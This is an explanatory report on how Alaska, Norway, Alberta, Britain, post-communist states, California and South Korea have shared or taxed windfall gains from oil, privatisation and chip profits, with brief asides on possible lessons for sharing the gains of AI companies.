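APFC (2026), the state corporation that manages Alaska's fund, valued it at $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026, or about $124,000 for each of roughly 740,000 residents. Alaskans could not simply vote to share out the whole fund, because the state constitution forbids spending the principal, which makes up four-fifths of the total.

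### How Alaska came to save

The oil at Prudhoe Bay lay under state-owned land. In September 1969, when its annual budget was $124 million, Alaska auctioned drilling rights in the area for about $900 million. Legislators quickly spent the money, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). Many Alaskans came to believe that the state had wasted it, although a good deal of it went to things like schools and roads.

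In 1976 Alaska voters approved, by about two to one, a constitutional amendment requiring the state to put at least 25% of its royalties and other mineral income into a permanent fund, which it may invest but not spend. The first deposit was $734,000, according to APFC's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

Alaskans created the fund partly because they distrusted the politicians spending the oil windfall, and partly because they worried about what would happen when the oil ran out. In survey experiments by Kuziemko and colleagues, distrust of government lowered support for most anti-poverty programmes. The Alaskan vote suggests that distrust can also raise support for a scheme when it takes money out of politicians' reach.

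The amendment protected the principal but left the fund's income to the legislature. Jay Hammond, the governor from 1974 to 1982, wanted to pay some of that income to individuals. He reasoned that residents who received a yearly cheque would defend the fund against groups that wanted to spend it. The payments were a practical answer to Olson's problem because they gave a large, unorganised group something to lose.

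### Larger payments for longer residence

The first dividend law, passed in 1980, would have given each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. A one-year resident would have received $50, and someone who had lived there since statehood would have received $1,050. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued, and in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against the state.

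The Court asked only whether the different payments rationally served a legitimate purpose, which is usually an easy test to pass. Alaska said it was encouraging people to stay, but a later payment for living there in 1965 couldn't have influenced anyone's decision to do so. It also argued that if everyone shared equally, residents would press for quick, risky returns before population growth diluted their shares. The Court replied that this didn't justify rewarding years of residence before the law existed.

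The remaining argument was that long-standing residents deserved more for what they had contributed. The Court held that this was not a legitimate purpose. It reasoned that a state that could pay dividends by length of residence could also set taxes or university fees that way, and would end up with permanent classes of citizens. The justices also quoted an Alaskan legislator who had pointed out that the state couldn't have built its oil pipeline without newcomers.

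Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but not with this reasoning. She thought a wish to reward past contributions was "neither inherently invidious nor irrational", especially where people had endured years of hardship. She objected instead that the scheme treated people who moved to Alaska worse than those already there.

Alaska's old-timers were insiders in the sense used here, with a claim based on having arrived early. They resemble early employees at a start-up, who also took a chance on somewhere unpromising. The ruling restricts governments, so companies can still reward early arrival. But an American state that set up an AI dividend could not pay more to people who had lived there before the boom. It could still require a short period of residence, as Alaska does now with its 12-month minimum.

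The legislature had a fallback law ready, and the first cheques, for $1,000 each, went out in June 1982. Equal payments probably helped the dividend last, because new arrivals were a large share of the electorate and would have had little to defend under the original plan.

### Two rules for the same money

State law still contains a formula for the dividend. Alaska Statutes' *Sec. 37.13.140. Income* (2018) makes 21% of the fund's net income over the last five years available for distribution, and Alaska Statutes' *Sec. 37.13.145. Disposition of income* (2018) sends half of that to dividends:

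Money for dividends = ½ × 21% × (five years' net income)

Net income counts interest, rents, company dividends and profits on investments the fund has sold, but not paper gains. In his budget for 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a formula dividend costing $2.37 billion, or about $3,650 each for some 650,000 people. That implies net income of about $22.6 billion over five years, since the formula takes 21% of that income (about $4.75 billion) and pays out half.

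The formula's five-year window smooths out good and bad years. Net income was $8.2 billion in the year to June 2026, according to APFC's *Ethics, Audit & Cybersecurity Committee Meeting* (2026). That income adds about $1,320 per person to the formula dividend in each of five consecutive years.

A 2018 law added a second rule, which limits the total amount the legislature may take from the fund. The limit began at 5.25% of the fund's average value and is now 5%. The average covers five years and skips the most recent one, so officials know the figure well in advance. For the budget year that began in July 2026, the average was $79.9 billion, so the limit was $4.0 billion.

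Dividends and public services must both come from that $4.0 billion. A formula dividend would take about 59% of it. Because the fund now supplies about two-thirds of the state's general revenue, that would leave a very large gap in the budget. The 2018 law didn't repeal the old formula or set which use comes first, and the legislature has had to decide that every year.

The constitution protects the dollars in the principal but not their buying power. To keep up with inflation, the legislature has to vote to move some earnings into the principal, and it made no such transfer in seven of the eleven years from 2016 to 2026. APFC puts the accumulated shortfall at $4.6 billion. That money is still in the fund, but in an account the legislature can spend from. The account held $10.6 billion of uncommitted earnings in June 2026, and only an ordinary statute limits how fast legislators can spend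 it.

### Jobs and poverty

A common objection to cash payments is that people will stop working. Using studies of lottery winners, Jones and Marinescu calculate that the dividend should have reduced the share of Alaskans in work by about 1.7 percentage points. But people also spend the dividend locally, which should have created enough jobs to raise that share by about 1.0 point, leaving an expected net loss of 0.7 points.

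They compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington. They chose the weights so that the average matched Alaska's employment, age mix, education and industries between 1977 and 1981. This average, which economists call a synthetic control, represents Alaska without the dividend.

From 1982 to 2014, employment in Alaska was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, with a margin of error from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher. Part-time work was 1.8 points higher, from a base of about 10% of the population, and the increase was clearest among married women. Jones and Marinescu ran the same comparison for every other state and other starting years. About 94% of those 1,836 tests, none of which involved a dividend, gave a larger employment gap than Alaska's.

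The result makes a collapse in work very unlikely, but it can't rule out the expected 0.7-point loss, which is well within the margin of error. Alaska also abolished its income tax in 1980, which could have raised employment and hidden some of the dividend's effect. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 55% of Alaskans said the dividend had no effect on how much people work, 21% saw a positive effect and 16% a negative one. Opponents of the dividend have not been able to make much of a case that it causes idleness.

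Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that the dividend keeps between 15,000 and 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year. They couldn't take this number directly from official figures, because the Census Bureau asks only people aged 15 and over about their income and so misses dividends paid for children. Berman later found that the effect was largest among Alaska Natives in rural areas, and that it had weakened since 2000. These estimates subtract the dividend from people's income and assume that their other income would have been the same without it, which seems reasonable given the dividend's small effect on work.

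The dividend's effect on inequality is less settled. Katherine Kozminski and Jungho Baek concluded in 2017 that it had widened income gaps, perhaps because richer households invest their cheques. But they followed only one state over time, and other changes in Alaska's economy may have affected the result. The effect of cutting the dividend is easier to work out. Taking $1,000 from each member of a family of four costs it 10% of an income of $40,000, but only 1% of an income of $400,000. ISER (2026), the University of Alaska's economic research institute, compared ways of closing the state's deficit and found that cutting the dividend was the most regressive and a progressive income tax the least.

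### Votes, vetoes and schools

In September 1999, after oil prices fell, Alaska held an advisory vote on whether to use some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. Under the ballot question, the state would first pay dividends and protect the fund against inflation. About 83% voted no. Opponents had warned that dividends would shrink once politicians could use the earnings, and many voters evidently found that warning more believable than the promise on the ballot.

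In 1999 Alaskans voted against spending the fund's earnings on state government, and the dividend cut they feared came 17 years later. Oil prices more than halved after 2014, and the state ran deficits of billions of dollars. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Several current and former legislators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needs a yearly appropriation like any other spending. In 2018 the legislature began using the fund's earnings to pay for state government without holding another vote.

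Dunleavy won the governorship that year after promising to restore the full dividend. He has proposed it in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature has rejected it every time (Sabbatini, 2026, *First the House budget had no PFD*).

| Year | What the formula would have paid | What residents received |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $2,050 | $1,022 |
| 2025 | about $3,890 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | about $3,650 | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs |

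In most years the legislature has paid well below the formula, but rarely less than $1,000. The lowest payment since 2016 was $992 in 2020 (Fortune, 2025). In 2022, an election year with high oil prices, residents got $3,284. Residents' small claims, which add up to millions of dollars, seem to have protected a minimum payment, but too few legislators defended the formula.

The 2026 budget shows how the bargaining works. The state House's first draft set the dividend at zero as a placeholder. In April the finance committee voted 6–5 to raise it to more than $3,650. Representative Neal Foster, who voted for the increase, said, "This is the people's money." But most of the money would have come from a reserve that legislators can open only with a three-quarters vote in both chambers, and the committee's other leaders said there weren't enough votes. The House later settled on about $1,500,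 and the final budget set aside $674 million for a $1,000 dividend, according to the Legislative Finance Division.

Legislators who oppose the full dividend usually argue that it would crowd out other spending. The governor's plan would have left a deficit of about $1.5 billion, according to the Legislative Finance Division's *A Frank Budget Conversation* (2026). In an earlier year, the Juneau Empire's *Balanced state budget next year can include a $1,535 PFD* reported that the state could balance its budget with a $1,535 dividend and an extra $680 per pupil for schools, but that a formula dividend would leave it more than $1.2 billion short. When war in Iran pushed up oil prices in 2026, the state gave schools $115 million of the unexpected revenue, according to Smith's *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* (2026). The $200 energy payments to nearly 600,000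 people cost about the same.

An income tax could pay for both, and it would reach high earners and the roughly one in five Alaska workers who live out of state. The House passed one in 2017, but the Senate voted it down. Cutting the dividend requires no new tax forms or vote to raise taxes. It also suits well-off households, which would lose little from a smaller cheque but pay most of an income tax.

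The public may be more willing than the legislature to bring back an income tax to keep the dividend. In 1984, about seven in ten Alaskans said they would rather end the dividend than bring back an income tax. When the 2017 survey offered a similar choice, nearly two-thirds preferred the tax. This is a very clear case of Pierson's policy feedback, since the main change was that people had received the dividend for 33 more years. Still, choosing a tax in a poll is a weak commitment when nobody is collecting it.

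The dividend is popular, but Alaskans have been less willing to tax the oil companies. In 2014 they narrowly voted to keep a law that had cut the companies' taxes, and in 2020 they rejected an increase by about 58% to 42%, after a campaign in which the industry heavily outspent its opponents. The dividend gave voters no direct reason to support higher oil taxes, because these would not have raised the next payment. The fund receives a share of royalties, and its cheques depend mostly on investment returns.

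Several proposals would replace the yearly fight over the dividend with a fixed split of the 5% draw. Juneau Empire's *With bipartisan support, Alaska Senate panel again proposes new '75/25' PFD formula* describes a Senate committee's proposal to give a quarter of the draw to dividends, which would now mean about $1,500 each. Dunleavy wants half, or around $3,000 each, written into the constitution and partly paid for by a seasonal sales tax, according to his budget office (OMB 2026). Neither proposal has passed. An amendment needs two-thirds of both chambers and a public vote, so each side can block the other's version.

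### The corporations that share with one another

Alaska also has a scheme in which private companies share revenue. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new Native-owned corporations. Some of the twelve regional corporations in the state stood to get land with oil or minerals, and others did not. The settlement act therefore requires each of them to share 70% of its timber and mineral revenue among all twelve, in proportion to the number of Natives enrolled in each.

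If one corporation has 10% of the enrolled Natives and makes $100 million from a mine, it keeps $30 million and receives $7 million of the shared $70 million, or $37 million in all. The other eleven split $63 million. Each must then pass on at least half of what it receives to village corporations and to shareholders who don't belong to one.

The Act didn't define "revenue". If the mine brings in $100 million but costs $60 million to run, a corporation that had to share 70% of the full $100 million would be left with $37 million, including its own portion of the shared money, which wouldn't cover its costs. If it could deduct any cost it chose, it might report nothing to share. The corporations spent about a decade in court over which costs could be deducted before sharing, and ended the litigation in 1982 with a long agreement that sends further disputes to arbitration. An AI company's pledge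 to share its profits would need the same kind of definition, and the company would have more ways to shift costs.

The rule has lasted for more than fifty years. NANA, the corporation that owns the land under the Red Dog zinc mine, has passed well over $1 billion to the other corporations. It helped that Congress fixed the split before most corporations knew what lay under their land. The people with the best prospects still objected. Leaders on the Arctic Slope, which had oil and a vast territory, wanted Congress to divide the settlement by land area instead of population.

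The law gave shares only to Natives alive on December 18, 1971, so those born later had to inherit them. Later amendments let shareholders vote to issue stock to younger people, which dilutes their own holdings. Several corporations have done so, but others haven't. This is the Zobel problem inside a private company, where existing owners decide whether to admit newcomers.

### Norway's fund without cheques

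Norway claimed the resources under its part of the seabed in 1963, six years before companies found a major oil field there. It taxes oil profits at 78%, combining the ordinary company tax and a special petroleum tax. It also owns stakes in many fields and most of Equinor, the country's largest oil company.

Companies accept this rate partly because the state shares their costs. Since 2022 the special tax has in effect refunded about 56% of what a company invests and taken the same share of what the investment returns. A company that invests 100 puts in only 44 of its own money. If the field returns 130, the state takes 72.8 and the company keeps 57.2, a 30% gain on its 44, the same as without the special tax. The ordinary company tax of 22% still applies. A tax designed like this falls mainly on economic rent, so it can be very high without driving away worthwhile projects.

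The Norwegian parliament created the fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. All the state's net petroleum income goes into the fund, and the government withdraws money only to cover the gap between its spending and other taxes. Since 2001, a guideline has tied withdrawals to the fund's expected return after inflation. The guideline was 4% of the fund's value until 2017 and has been 3% since.

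At the end of 2025, Norway's fund held about 21 trillion kroner, or roughly $2.1 trillion. Three percent of that is about $11,000 per resident and covers around a quarter of the government's budget. Norwegians receive it as hospitals, pensions and lower taxes. Individuals can't easily see this benefit, so Pierson's theory would predict weak loyalty to the fund, yet no governing party has tried to abandon it.

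The best test of support for Norway's scheme, and a harder one than an opinion poll, is that it survived being run by its critics. The Progress Party opposed the spending guideline in 2001 and campaigned for years to use more oil money at home. It joined the government in 2013, and its leader, Siv Jensen, was finance minister when the spending limit fell from 4% to 3%.

Limiting spending from the fund has been fairly easy, though, because the fund more than doubled between 2017 and 2025, and 3% of it is now worth far more than 4% was before. Governments went above 3% during the pandemic, as the guideline allows in a downturn. Nobody knows how voters would react if share prices fell for ten years and the budget had to shrink as a result.

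Norway also saves its windfalls. When gas prices soared in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, the state earned about 1.3 trillion kroner from petroleum and put it into the fund. Alaska is required to save only a quarter of its royalties, so a price rise there quickly starts an argument over who gets the rest.

Norway's example is hard to copy in a country with different politics. In an experiment by Almås and colleagues, Norwegians were much more willing than Americans to split a lottery prize equally. A public that already favours sharing, and trusts officials to do it, may not need a cheque to believe that gains are being shared. The fund could be more a result of those attitudes than a cause of them.

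### Alberta's missing savings

The Canadian province of Alberta set up its Heritage Savings Trust Fund in 1976, the year of Alaska's amendment, and at first deposited 30% of its oil and gas income. In the early 1980s it halved that share and began spending the fund's investment income. It stopped regular deposits in 1987, when the fund held about C$12 billion. The fund held about the same amount in the early 2000s, but inflation had cut its buying power by a third.

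Albertans benefited from the oil, mainly through low taxes, and they still pay no provincial sales tax. In 2006, the government had a large surplus and sent almost every resident C$400. The payment came from the budget, not the Heritage Fund, and was never repeated, so it gave residents no reason to ask how the fund was doing.

Comparing Alberta with Alaska suggests that legal protection matters. Alberta's saving rule was an ordinary law that a majority could change in a bad year, while Alaska's was in its constitution, and deposits there continued through the 1986 oil price crash. The dividend may also have helped Alaska keep saving, but Norway did so without one. Alaska also had far more oil revenue per resident, which made saving easier. Alberta's government now aims to grow its fund from about C$30 billion in 2025 to C$250 billion by 2050, which still depends on future governments choosing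 to save.

### Public ownership came first

The principal of Alaska's fund has lasted through ten governors, and Norway's fund has lasted through governments of the left and right. This is good reason to think that a well-protected fund can last for decades. The dividend's record is more mixed. Alaska has paid it every year since 1982 but has stopped following the rule for calculating it. An AI fund could easily end up the same way, unable to pay its dividend in full but with too much public support for the dividend to abolish it.

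The two cases can't show whether seeing insiders get rich raises or lowers support for sharing. Alaska's state government got its oil land after statehood, and Norway's government claimed the seabed before anyone had found oil there. Oil companies made large profits in both places, but under leases and licences from a public owner, so nobody had to persuade voters that the public had a claim. A government that wanted half of an AI company's stock would be asking existing owners to give something up, which Alaskans never had to do to start their dividend.

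There is also no record of public opinion from before the schemes existed that would allow a fair comparison. The Alaskan surveys of 1984 and 2017 both came after the first cheques. Alaska's 1976 vote followed a visible windfall, but people were angry at politicians for spending public money, not at private fortunes.

Norway's special petroleum tax of 1975 is closer to a late claim. Companies had been working under licences since 1965, paying fairly moderate taxes, when oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974 and gave them a windfall. Parliament responded with the special tax, at first 25% on top of the ordinary taxes. The companies protested but mostly stayed, because the oil was in Norwegian waters and still profitable after tax. This shows that a government can take back part of a gain that insiders were already counting on, at least where the state owns the resource and the companies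 can't move it elsewhere.

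## Privatisation in Britain and Russia: how publics answered gains already made

When governments privatised state companies in the 1980s and 1990s, managers and early buyers made their gains before voters reacted, the reverse of the order in Alaska and Norway. British voters later elected a government that imposed a one-off tax on the gains. In the former communist countries, most people wanted the new owners to pay more or lose the companies, but fewer than a third wanted the state to keep them.

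### Cheap shares and a pig called Cedric

The British government discovered the appeal of underpricing by accident. In 1982 it sold Amersham International, which made radioactive materials for medicine, and the shares rose 32% on their first day. *A survey of the liberalisation of public enterprises in the UK* (Pollitt, 1999) reports that ministers then made discounts a policy to attract people who had never owned shares. Buyers of British Telecom (BT) in 1984 paid 50p of the 130p price up front, and the part-paid shares closed at 93p on the first day, according to figures the government gave Parliament. That was a gain of 86%, or about £1.3 billion on some three billion shares. Buyers of the ten water companies in 1989 made about 40%.

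Anyone with a few hundred pounds could apply for shares in the British privatisations, so the gains spread far more widely than gains from shares in an AI company do. Polls that Pollitt cites still found majorities against the sales, from 56% against selling BT to 72% against selling water and electricity. But the public applied for far more shares than the government offered, and voters re-elected the Conservatives in 1987.

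Stronger anger came years later, over executive pay. In late 1994 British Gas raised the basic salary of its chief executive, Cedric Brown, by 75% to £475,000. It had just announced plans to cut 25,000 jobs, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Pig of a Day for British Gas* (1995). The Christian Science Monitor's *British CEO Pay Raises Stir Public Resentment* adds that the company told staff in the same week to keep their pay rises below 3%. At the annual meeting in May 1995, protesters paraded a pig named Cedric outside while small shareholders berated Brown for five hours. The pension funds and insurers then voted to keep him and his pay, The Independent reported.

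Brown's pay rise was worth about £200,000 a year, or roughly a penny for each British Gas customer. BT's first-day gain was more than 6,000 times as large and seems to have caused much less anger. If that pattern holds generally, the pay of a few well-known AI executives could matter more politically than the total that insiders hold.

### The 1997 windfall tax

Labour had opposed the privatisations, and its 1997 manifesto promised a one-off levy on the utilities. It won by a landslide and announced the tax two months later. The U.S. Supreme Court's *PPL Corp. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2013) attributes the victory partly to this promise, but Labour had led the polls for more than four years, so the promise was probably a minor reason.

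UK Parliament's *Finance (No. 2) Act 1997* (1997) treated each company as if the government should have sold it for nine times its average annual profit in its first years in private hands, usually four. The company owed 23% of the gap between that figure and the actual sale value:

Tax = 23% × (9 × average annual profit − sale value)

Suppose the government sold a company for £500 million, and the company then earned an average of £100 million a year. Nine times that profit is £900 million, which is £400 million more than the sale price. A 23% tax on the difference is £92 million.

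The U.S. Supreme Court found that Britain's windfall tax was in effect a tax on profits. The formula allowed a company a yearly profit of one-ninth of its sale value, here about £55.6 million, and took 51.7% of anything above that. Over four years the company in the example earned about £178 million more than its allowance, and 51.7% of that is again £92 million. The case arose because PPL, a US company that part-owned an English electricity firm, wanted to subtract its share of the tax from its US tax bill. The Court agreed, so the US Treasury indirectly paid part of the windfall tax.

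Godsmark (1997) reported in *Budget '97* that the formula's ratio of nine was close to the lowest average ratio of share price to profit among the companies. With a ratio of ten, the company in the example would have owed £115 million. Godsmark also quotes an analyst who complained that the formula didn't distinguish between companies the state had sold too cheaply and those that had become more efficient. Suppose the company had been earning £55.6 million a year when the government sold it, and later raised its profits through better management. By the government's own ratio, £500 million was a fair price, but the company would still have owed £92 million.

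The tax raised about £5.2 billion from some 30 companies, or roughly £90 for each person in Britain. The government spent most of it on the New Deal, a programme of training and subsidised work for unemployed people, mainly the young. Bond, Klemm and Simpson (2001), in *Labour and business taxes*, call the link between the tax and the programme notional, because the government could have paid for the programme from any other tax.

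Bond and colleagues' main criticism is that the tax missed many of the people who had made the gains. Someone who bought a BT share for 50p and sold it for 93p on the first day kept the whole gain, while the cost fell on whoever held the share when the market learned of the tax. Companies that had bought utilities since privatisation made the same complaint before the election, according to The Independent's *Labour windfall begins to rot*. Calculations by the economist John Kay suggest that early shareholders often did much better than later ones. Shares in BAA, which ran Heathrow airport, beat the market by 52% in their first two years and then lagged it by 36%.

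A windfall tax on an AI company several years after its listing would have the same flaw. Employees who had already sold their shares would pay nothing, and the pension funds that bought those shares would bear the cost.

Labour did not take the companies back into public ownership, and in October 1997 the cost led it to drop a plan to renationalise Railtrack, which ran the rail network. It also didn't set up a permanent scheme for sharing the gains. No household received a payment that it could trace to the tax, so voters had nothing like Alaska's dividend to defend.

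### Vouchers, insiders and loans for shares

Russia privatised faster than Britain, and its courts and regulators were much weaker. In 1992 the government began giving every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles to exchange for shares in state companies. But most companies chose an option that let their managers and workers buy 51% of the shares first, at prices that inflation had made trivial. By 1994 insiders owned about two-thirds of the typical privatised firm. Many other citizens sold their vouchers for a little cash or put them into investment funds that later collapsed.

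Russia's loans-for-shares deals of late 1995 caused the most lasting resentment, although they covered only about a dozen companies. The government was short of money before a presidential election, so it borrowed from banks and gave them shares in companies as security. Banks that organised the auctions tended to win them. Menatep, Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, handled the bidding for 45% of the oil company Yukos. It won the stake for $159 million, only $9 million above the starting price, after the organisers turned away a rival bid. The government never repaid the loans, and the lenders ended up with the companies.

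Other countries used different methods. Czech citizens could buy a booklet of voucher points for about a week's pay and use the points to bid for shares. Hungary sold many firms for cash, often to foreigners.

### What people wanted done about it

*Who Wants to Revise Privatization and Why?* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues, 2007) reports on an autumn 2006 survey in which interviewers asked about 1,000 people in each of 28 post-communist countries what should happen to most privatised companies.

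| What should happen to the companies | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| The state takes them back and keeps them | 29% |
| The state takes them back and resells them more transparently | 17% |
| The owners keep them if they pay what the assets are worth | 35% |
| The owners keep them, with no change | 19% |

More than ten years after many of the sales, four in five people wanted something done about them. The same economists used a stricter measure in *Who Wants To Revise Privatization?* (2009), counting only people who would take the companies away from their owners. The average was 46.7%, and countries ranged from 24.8% in the Czech Republic to 67.8% in Azerbaijan.

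Resentment of the owners did not necessarily lead to support for state ownership. About 71% chose an answer that left the companies in private hands. The most popular answer is close to Britain's windfall tax, since it makes the owners pay for their bargain but lets them keep the business. The 29% who chose state ownership may overstate enthusiasm for it, because respondents could give only one answer. Someone who thought the sales unfair and expected a resale to be just as crooked might have chosen the state as the least bad option.

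Personal experience predicted people's answers fairly well. In the 2009 paper, entrepreneurs were 5.1 percentage points less likely than others to want companies taken from their owners, and managers and professionals were 4.1 points less likely. Older people, the unemployed and those who had suffered hardship in the 1990s were more likely to want it. The 2007 paper tries to separate the motives behind people's answers. People who had lost wages or sold possessions mostly thought the sales unfair, while people who had cut back on food had also lost faith in private ownership. Better-off people were more likely to want the owners to pay, but less likely to want the state to keep the companies.

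Denisova and colleagues also found no robust difference between countries that had favoured insiders when transferring companies and those that had favoured outsiders, or between vouchers and direct sales. This is evidence against the simple idea that insider capture turns the public against private owners, but it isn't strong, because the comparison covers fewer than 30 countries and governments using the same method on paper could differ greatly in how honestly they applied it.

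In well-governed democracies, entrepreneurs and professionals were much less keen than other people to undo the sales, whereas in badly governed countries the two groups gave similar answers. Denisova and colleagues argue that this is because skilled people gain from private ownership only if officials can't take the proceeds. Opinion on AI fortunes in rich democracies might therefore split widely between people with good prospects in the industry and everyone else.

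### California votes on its billionaires

In November 2026 Californians voted on a much larger levy on existing fortunes. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on most of the wealth of people worth more than $1 billion, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). It would have applied to anyone above that threshold who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. The healthcare workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*).

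The vote took place two weeks before Anthropic's listing, so it can't show how Californians reacted to those fortunes, but it fits Olson's account of small groups. Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times what supporters spent but less than half a cent for each dollar of tax at stake.

Besides money, opposition from Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, and the state's largest teachers' union probably contributed to the defeat. In June the union behind the measure offered to cut the rate to 2%, but Newsom's office still called the tax fundamentally flawed, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

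Californians still supported some taxes on the rich. On the same ballot, they made permanent a higher tax rate on incomes above $371,000, a contrast noted in LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026). Voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted an 8.4% rate on income above the same level. These taxes apply to annual income, and none requires the state to value a private company.

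Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, report that billionaires put $159 million behind it and that the campaign presented it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts. The attempt to tax the billionaires' fortunes therefore left those fortunes better protected than before, and it also blocked milder versions of the tax. California could still raise income tax on AI employees, but it couldn't tax their shareholdings unless voters passed another ballot measure to undo the ban.

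| | Britain, 1997 | California, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would pay | Privatised utilities | Residents worth more than $1 billion |
| What the tax measured | Past profits, compared with the sale price | Total wealth, whatever its source |
| Could the payer move away? | Hardly | Yes, before the cut-off date |
| Result | Raised about £5.2 billion | Rejected |

The British tax was easier to justify, because the government had sold the companies and could say it had charged too little. Californians had never owned the technology companies, so the campaign had to argue that billionaires should pay because they were rich and hospitals needed the money. Sanders argues for taking AI stock on the grounds that the public helped create the technology.

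### Objections to taxing gains after the fact

In *Is it time for a windfall tax?* (2022), Stuart Adam, an economist at Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies, accepts that the shareholders did nothing to earn their good luck. But he objects that a retrospective windfall tax is arbitrary, because it hits some windfalls and ignores others, and that governments don't compensate companies for bad luck. He thinks it is usually better to say in advance how much tax people will owe in different circumstances. That would be easy to do for AI profits that don't exist yet, but harder for shares that have already risen.

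Economists see an advantage in taxing past profits, since companies can't change what they have already earned to avoid the tax. In *The windfall tax*, Chennells adds that people must also believe the tax won't be repeated. British governments have made that hard to believe by taxing banks in 1981, utilities in 1997 and North Sea oil and gas in 2022, as the Institute for Government's *Windfall taxes* records. Labour kept its promise not to tax the utilities again, but companies in other industries could reasonably wonder whether they would be next. The 2022 levy applied to future profits, and governments later raised its rate from 25% to 38% and extended it to 2030.

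Opponents of Proposition 40 warned that billionaires would leave and take their income tax with them. A hypothetical resident worth $10 billion who paid $30 million a year in state income tax would have owed $500 million under the levy, almost 17 years' worth of those payments, so the state would have come out ahead even if she left straight after paying. If she left before the cut-off date, the state would have lost both the levy and her income tax. The union published its plan in the autumn of 2025, which would have given her a few weeks to leave. Because the tax never took effect, nobody can say how many people would have left over it.

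The effect on trust in property rights depends on how large the levy is and who controls it. Suppose a start-up has a 5% chance of becoming worth 30 times what investors put in, and is otherwise worthless. Each dollar invested has an expected value of $1.50. If investors expect a 5% levy on the winners, that falls to about $1.43, and they will probably still invest. If they expect the government to take half, it falls to 75 cents, and they won't. A transfer of half of today's AI stock would therefore do the most damage if people expected later companies to be treated the same way.

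Denisova and colleagues describe how distrust can reinforce itself. Owners who expect to lose their companies invest less, which makes them look like bad owners and increases support for taking the companies away. Politicians can also use the public's anger to enrich their allies. Russia's government recovered Yukos through retrospective tax bills after arresting Khodorkovsky in 2003, and most of the company's assets went to Rosneft, a state-controlled oil company. Ukraine's government took back the steelworks Kryvorizhstal, which its predecessor had sold in 2004 for about $800 million to a group that included the president's son-in-law. It resold the company for $4.8 billion in a televised auction in 2005.

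## Chip bonuses and the citizen dividend proposal in South Korea

British and Russian voters reacted to the privatisation fortunes years after insiders had made them. In South Korea, a senior official proposed sharing the gains with every citizen only eight months after the first big bonus deal for chip workers. In between, Samsung's workers demanded more than their rivals had won, and a lawmaker called for part of the profits to go to farmers. Each claim seems to have encouraged the next, but all of them arose from the same boom in memory chips.

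### From SK hynix to Samsung

Under a September 2025 agreement, SK hynix gives staff 10% of its operating profit for ten years. In February 2026 it paid them an average of about $95,000 each. By April, The Korea Times (2026) was reporting estimates of around 700 million won (about $470,000) per worker for the year. Samsung employees who made much the same chips had their bonuses capped at half their base salary.

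Samsung's largest union grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, over half of the company's 130,000 employees in South Korea, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). JURIST names SK hynix's bonus system as the main cause of the dispute. The union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, said about 200 Samsung employees had left for SK hynix in four months, out of a chip workforce of about 78,000. Most of the new members were evidently reacting to what SK hynix employees earned, not planning to move there.

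Average pay at Samsung rose to about 158 million won in 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *Samsung strike exposes AI-era pay divide, raises HBM supply risks*, but SK hynix's rose by more than half to about 185 million. The tunnel effect would predict patience from Samsung's workers, since they had good reason to think they were next, but they organised instead. Hope may do less to keep people patient when they can name the employer who owes them the money.

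The union asked for 15% of operating profit, a 7% pay rise and an end to the cap. On a projected profit of 300 trillion won, 15% would have been more than 40 trillion won, above the 37.7 trillion that Samsung spent on research and development in 2025, The Korea Times reported. Management offered about 13%, but only for 2026. The two-point difference was worth about 6 trillion won that year. The bigger disagreement was over whether Samsung would write the formula into the contract or decide on a bonus each year, according to The Next Web's *Samsung wants its union back at the table* (2026).

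The union threatened to strike for 18 days from May 21. A one-day walkout in April had cut production during the affected shift by 18% in memory and by 58% in the foundry, which makes chips designed by other companies. Gioino cites industry estimates that the full strike could cost 30 trillion to 100 trillion won. Lindbeck and Snower describe this kind of bargaining power.

The government had a lot to lose too, because Samsung accounts for about a quarter of the country's exports. After mediation failed, Labour Minister Kim Young-hoon joined the talks himself, which ministers very rarely do for a single company. The two sides reached a deal on May 20, about eight hours before the strike was due to start.

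### What Samsung agreed to pay

Under the deal, Samsung's chip division sets aside 10.5% of its profit for an uncapped special bonus, paid entirely in company shares. Of this pool, 40% goes to the whole division and 60% to its separate business units, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces New "Special Performance Bonus" for Semiconductors* (2026). The older bonus continues, still capped at half of salary. JURIST puts the total pool at 11.5% to 12% of operating profit, and the older bonus probably accounts for the difference.

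The scheme runs for at least ten years. According to *Samsung strike averted but bonuses of $416,000 for some stoke concern* (Shim and Yang, 2026), it pays out only if the chip division's annual operating profit exceeds 200 trillion won from 2026 to 2028, and 100 trillion won from 2029 to 2035. At 200 trillion won, the pool would be 21 trillion won, or about 270 million won per person, and the average chip worker would lose all of that in a slightly worse year. SK hynix staff, by contrast, get 10% of whatever the company earns.

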